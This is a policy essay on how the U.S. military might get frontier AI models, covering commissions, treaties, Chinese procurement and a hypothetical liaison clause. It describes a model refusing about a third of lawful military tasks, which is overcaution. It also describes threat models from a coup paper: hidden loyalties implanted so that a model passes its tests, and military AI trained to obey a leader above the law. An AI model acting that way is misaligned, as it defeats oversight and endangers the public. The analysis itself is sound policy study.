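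Anthropic's most useful protection is probably its freedom not to sell. The British and French defence ministries could not buy warheads elsewhere, but the Pentagon has several AI suppliers, so it can usually let one leave. That freedom protects Anthropic only if refusing to sell does not cost it too much. Anthropic told the court that if the penalties were reinstated, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The Defense Production Act could also take away its choice. Hegseth has not carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether it lets him force a company to supply a model without its restrictions.

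Congress has the most power to change this but has used it least. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees when he excludes a supplier. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered, and Congress did not ask for more information. After the June memorandum, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

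Congress could address the designation by adding a requirement of hostile intent to section 4713, though Henderson thinks the section already has one. It could also address the original dispute by prohibiting the mass surveillance of Americans with AI and requiring a human decision before a weapon kills. Anthropic could then accept "all lawful uses" without giving up either of its prohibitions, because the law would already forbid what they cover, and Congress rather than a supplier would set the Pentagon's limits.

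## Proposals for a military liaison arrangement in frontier AI

Even if Congress set limits on what the armed forces may do with AI, someone would still have to decide which models they get, who tests those models first and what happens when a civilian agency objects. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic also raised the larger question of when a government would decide that a laboratory was too important to leave in private hands. Proposals for reorganising frontier AI range from a government crash programme to modest changes in testing, and several of them leave out military access.

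### A government programme

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people in every kind of thinking. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report.

They mainly suggested that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Secretary of Defense give the equipment those companies need a "DX rating". This is the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of a supplier's other business.

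Despite its name, this programme looks little like the Army's wartime one. The companies would be contractors, and the recommendation does not specify which agency would run the programme, who would own the weights or whether the armed forces could use the result. The Secretary of Defense's only stated role is to help with supplies. That role could still matter a good deal, because a department that decides who gets chips and power equipment first has influence over a programme even if another agency runs it.

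Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argues that the comparison between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly, but thinks AI could benefit from some of the surviving Manhattan Project institutions, now part of the Department of Energy. The department is civilian and has long experience of secret work and military customers. Defence members outnumber its representative on the Nuclear Weapons Council, and an AI programme placed in the department might well end up with a similar council.

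### A civilian commission

In 2023, the AI strategist Charles Jennings proposed a "Humane AI Commission" modelled loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission. According to *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he wanted to nationalise key parts of AI because he thought the technology was too powerful to leave mainly to the commercial incentives of a few laboratories. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, he again called for the government to test and approve the most advanced systems.

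In another version of the atomic model, the government would own the infrastructure and private companies would operate it. An article from OODA Loop rejects this, citing the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against nationalisation. It argues for light regulation and experiments driven by market demand.

The National Interest (2025) instead uses the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a model. That act let private companies develop nuclear technology commercially under a single federal regulator, which is a better fit for frontier AI. In 1946 the government already owned nearly the whole atomic industry, and the U.S. Congress promised "just compensation" to the few people who would lose fissionable material. Buying out the frontier AI developers would cost far more, since Anthropic alone was reportedly worth more than $900 billion in September 2026.

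Neither Act settles what obligations an AI commission should have to the armed forces. If Congress used the Atomic Energy Commission as a model, it would have to choose among copying the liaison committee, the appeal to the President, and the eventual transfer of most of the bombs to military custody, which was not part of the original plan.

### An international project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the precedent of Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, managed it and hired other companies to do the technical work.

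Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. For 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent, which required the support of at least some Europeans. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent for some of those decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely.

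The Pentagon influenced the choice of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on Earth, because they need only simple ground stations that troops might carry. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was working on lower satellites that moved across the sky. The government chose the geostationary kind, partly for military reasons and partly because it would serve poorer countries better. The Pentagon planned to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages, for which the armed forces built their own systems. Export controls then made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from those military systems.

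An AI project could not separate military and civilian work so easily. Forethought concedes that AGI's military uses would matter more than those of satellites, and that the United States might be less willing to share AGI. It suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or giving full technical access only to a few founders.

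Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, which its author calls a work in progress and expects to be wrong in many details. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

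The draft has no clause on what the members' defence ministries may see or use. Some of its other rules would affect them anyway:

- The weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The Pentagon could not get its own copy without five allies' consent.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. NSPM-11 aims to stop any company from disabling a system the forces depend on, but here eight foreign governments could do it.
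- The project would have to prevent its AI from being loyal to any single country or person, whereas an army wants a system that obeys its own commanders.

These rules make sense as protection against one country seizing the project. They would also give American defence officials strong reasons to oppose the project, or to keep a separate military programme as they did with satellites. But the treaty would require the project's approval for any very large training run in a member country, so the Pentagon could not build a rival frontier model without that approval.

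### Private development with better testing

The least disruptive proposals leave the companies in charge. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres assess models before the NSA's Director decides on them. The Department of Defense would choose the centres, and federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. NIST would have to consult the NSA and CISA before publishing its criteria for trusted partners.

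The defence side would therefore lose very little. It would have to listen to better evidence, and outsiders would know more about how the government chose the partners. Neither change would affect what the Pentagon may do with a model after buying it.

Some members of Congress want to go further. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before release and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers transparency and security testing. OpenAI has also published a blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), prompted by concerns that include cyber attacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan (2026), in a critical reading with the same title, notes that OpenAI published it the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

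*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* also proposes keeping development in private companies, but would encourage people around the world to buy shares in them. It argues that this is more practical than a Manhattan Project or an Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Foreign shareholders would share in the profits without getting the weights, though the Pentagon might still worry about their influence on a supplier.

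Under private ownership, the armed forces get only the access they can negotiate. In March 2026 a reporter asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether its government contracts would compel it to give the Department of Defense access to an AGI, presumably the model defence officials would most want. She said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy," according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

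### The case for fast and broad access

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assess NSPM-11. Nguyen writes that the national security agencies depend on a technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He thinks the agencies should adopt it quickly, test it thoroughly and buy from several rival companies so that none becomes a choke point.

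Supporters of fast access also argue that if Chinese forces receive the best civilian models at once while American forces wait for a committee, the delay could lead to more deaths in a war. Since 2007, China's leaders have pursued a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to let the armed forces draw on civilian technology and to open defence contracts to more competition.

The best public evidence on how this works for AI is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study of Chinese procurement records by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 suppliers that won at least two.

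Of these suppliers, 243 were companies that declared no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. But the state-owned companies' contracts were larger, averaging $747,000 against $170,000. Where the notices gave a price, state-owned companies received $242.9 million in total, companies with no declared state ownership $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The most successful company with no declared state ownership, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, while China Electronics Technology Group, a large state-owned defence company, won 90.

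China's armed forces clearly buy AI from a wide range of civilian firms. The records show companies bidding for mostly small jobs, but they do not show that the military can take whatever it wants from a leading laboratory. The notices that list prices total $535.5 million over two years, while the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four American developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The comparison is rough because a ceiling is not spending and the Chinese figure leaves out secret contracts.

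The study also counts drones, robots, simulators and many other things as AI, so it cannot be used to determine how soon Chinese units get the newest language models. McFaul and colleagues warn that they used only public documents and that many of the companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. They do not claim that military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found.

CSET's later study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, finds that the Chinese military published explicit requests for technology, including tools to generate and detect deepfakes. The military was probably trying to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. An army with automatic access to every company's work would have less need to publish such requests. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US for China's military-civilian fusion plan*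 reports that private firms are finally becoming important in defence procurement, but that bureaucracy, corruption and American sanctions are still obstacles.

This evidence supports making it easier for the Pentagon to buy AI quickly. It is a much weaker argument for giving the Pentagon a right to every model, because China's advantage, if it has one, seems to come at least partly from having many willing sellers.

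### The danger of exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the opposing argument. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and they may refuse. If AI systems replace them, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

1. A leader has military or government AI systems trained to obey him above the law.
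2. Somebody secretly builds a hidden loyalty into a model, which passes its tests and acts on that loyalty after the armed forces deploy it.
3. A few people have sole access to a model that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons, and use it to gain power.

The argument assumes that AI will become much more capable than it was when the paper came out, and that armed forces will give it jobs that soldiers now do, perhaps hurriedly during a crisis. But it does not require anyone to have bad intentions at the start. In one of its examples, designers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

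Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup, and that developers share their capabilities with several independent organisations. It advises against a single centralised project, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, unless one is necessary to reduce other risks.

People who want faster military access can reply that company executives are dangerous too, as the paper says, and that a general who has the same model as the company is a check on it. They can also point out that the Pentagon already buys from several developers. Horowitz adds that NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for how they use AI, under a President who answers to voters, an arrangement that experts from both parties have long wanted.

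These are good points, but having several suppliers does not help much if one person commands all their models. Horowitz himself doubts whether people will trust this White House to respect the limits on its power. And somebody attempting a coup from the top would exploit the legal chain of command.

The danger of exclusive access might be short-lived if other developers catch up quickly. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that other laboratories and eventually open models will match Mythos's hacking ability. No single group would then have a monopoly on it, but more small groups could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure.

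The two sides disagree more about secrecy than about access. The coup argument is strongest when one office has a model and nobody else knows, and weaker when the armed forces, civilian testers and congressional staff can all examine it, because each can notice what another is doing with it. A sensible arrangement could therefore give the Pentagon models quickly but require it to tell a civilian body which ones it has and how it has changed them. Intelligence agencies would object that even this reveals too much, which would be true for some operations.

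### Classifying AI research and weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much more secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that AI companies' training methods were already among America's most important defence secrets. He predicted that the government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that its core researchers would work in a secure facility.

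The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights. Anyone who steals them gets the benefit of the whole training process, and the developer cannot get them back. Training methods are harder to protect because researchers remember them when they change jobs. The methods may be just as valuable as the weights, since a rival with the methods and enough chips can train its own model.

The general classification rules would not cover most of this privately owned work. Congress could instead make some AI research secret from the moment it is created, as it did with atomic information. A student working at home who found a better way to train a model might then break the law by describing it online.

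Classifying AI research from the moment it is created would damage open science. Much of AI grew out of published research, and such secrecy would go against the policy of President Reagan's 1985 directive. Outsiders also find mistakes in published work, as they did with Dual_EC, and secrecy would make it harder to notice a hidden loyalty in a military model.

The free-speech objection is strongest for ideas that people work out for themselves, and the *Progressive* case left open whether the government can restrict those. Model weights may be easier to restrict than an article, since few people would read them to learn an argument. But judges might still object to a law that made every capable model secret, whether or not it was dangerous.

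Companies object on more practical grounds that they pay for training by selling access to businesses and the public, and a fully classified model could go only to cleared customers. The government would then have to replace the lost income or accept slower progress. Classifying the weights but letting customers use the model over a network would avoid most of this problem. Competitors could still train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation, which Nguyen lists among the threats that the government and companies are working together to counter.

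A company that classified its research would also need cleared staff, and would have to exclude many of its researchers because they are foreigners. Strictly protecting model weights and a few training methods, while publishing test results, would probably provide most of the security benefit with far fewer drawbacks.

### A liaison clause for AI

The following clause and dispute are an illustration in which the U.S. Congress has created a civilian AI Board with the power to approve each version of a frontier model before a company supplies it to the government. The clause is the one Congress wrote for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, with as few changes as possible.

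1. The Secretary of Defense appoints a Military Liaison Committee from the Department of Defense.
2. The Board advises and consults with the Committee on all frontier AI matters that the Committee deems to relate to military applications, including the testing, supply and modification of models and the control of information about them.
3. The Board keeps the Committee fully informed of these matters. The Committee keeps the Board fully informed of all the department's frontier AI activities.
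4. The Committee may make written recommendations to the Board.
5. If the Committee concludes that something the Board has done, proposes to do or has failed to do is adverse to the department's responsibilities, it may refer the matter to the Secretary. If the Secretary agrees, he may take it to the President, whose decision is final.

Suppose a military hacking unit finds that its model refuses about a third of the tasks it is given, all of them lawful. The department asks the developer for a version with fewer refusals, much as the Pentagon did in the disputed draft of its OpenAI contract. The developer is willing, but needs the Board's approval.

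The Committee decides that the request is military, so the Board has to consult the Committee. The Board asks which refusals have caused problems, and the Committee provides classified examples. The Board's testers find that the new version helps with the hacking tasks but is also much more willing to compile files on American citizens and to explain how to make a dangerous virus. The Board offers to approve a narrower version that refuses fewer hacking requests but refuses other requests as often as before.

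The Committee objects that the law already forbids spying on Americans without authority, and that a civilian board should not decide what a unit may ask its own software. The Board replies that a rule against misuse works less well when the software will help anybody who breaks it. Both positions are reasonable, and tests cannot settle the dispute because they disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

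The Committee refers the Board's refusal to the Secretary, who takes it to the President. The unit has to keep using the old version until the President decides. This delay favours the Board, whereas under the 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA a halt usually favoured the NSA. If the President sides with the department, the Board must approve the version it refused; otherwise, the unit gets the narrower one.

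### Where the clause breaks down

The President's decision binds the Board but not the developer, which might change its mind and decline to train the new version. The department would then have to find another supplier or try to compel the developer under the Defense Production Act. The Atomic Energy Commission, as part of the government, could not refuse after losing an appeal. An AI clause would at least have to give the developer a hearing, and preferably let the Board appeal as well, as the Space Act of 1958 let NASA do.

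If the department already has the weights on its own network, it could also avoid the dispute by training away the refusals itself. The Board's power over supply would then be useless, and the Board's only protection would be the Committee's duty to report what the department was doing. The armed forces neglected the same duty in 1947, when they did not tell the Atomic Energy Commission about a training exercise, and a modified file would be much easier to hide than an exercise. Congress could require the department to register every copy of the weights and every change to them, but an inspector could not easily prove that no other copy existed.

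Copying also weakens the President's power to reverse a decision. If he ordered the armed forces to delete a model, the Board would have to rely on their assurance that they had done so, whereas the Commission would know when a bomb had been returned.

The phrase "deems to relate to military applications" would cover nearly all AI work. Senator Vandenberg's critics had the same worry about reactors, but some atomic work in hospitals and power stations was of little military interest. An army can use better translation, programming or lorry scheduling. A Committee that claimed all of these would overwhelm itself and the Board with paperwork. Congress could instead list the subjects that require consultation, such as hacking, weapons and surveillance, and update the list as models gain new capabilities.

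The clause's worst problem is probably that disputes would take too long to settle. On the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the leading model changed about every seven weeks from 2024 to mid-2026. The first dispute over custody of the bombs took about ten months to settle, long enough at that rate for six new models to take the lead. Even the 60 days that NIST and the NSA allowed for the first stage of a dispute is longer than a model typically stays in the lead.

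The armed forces do not replace their software every time a new model takes the lead, so a late decision could still be useful. The President could also rule on a type of refusal rather than a single model version, and the ruling would apply to later models. But those models might behave differently enough to restart the dispute.

Congress could set a deadline of, say, two weeks for each stage, but it would also have to decide what happens when the deadline passes. If the department automatically got its version, it could win by refusing to compromise, and so could the Board if the old version stayed in use. Intelsat dealt with this by making approval easier after 60 days, but not automatic. For AI, the department could test the disputed version on an isolated network during the appeal, but not use it in operations. Testing would give both sides better evidence, but it would also give the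 military another copy of the weights.

The appeal would still end with the President, who also commands the armed forces. That is tolerable when the Pentagon and a civilian board honestly disagree about refusals, but it gives no protection if the President himself wants a model that will obey unlawful orders. Congress could require him to report each decision to its committees, as it did in 1987 when it let him overrule civilian computer standards. It could also ban some modifications outright, which would give the Board a legal ground for refusing them that the President could not remove on appeal.
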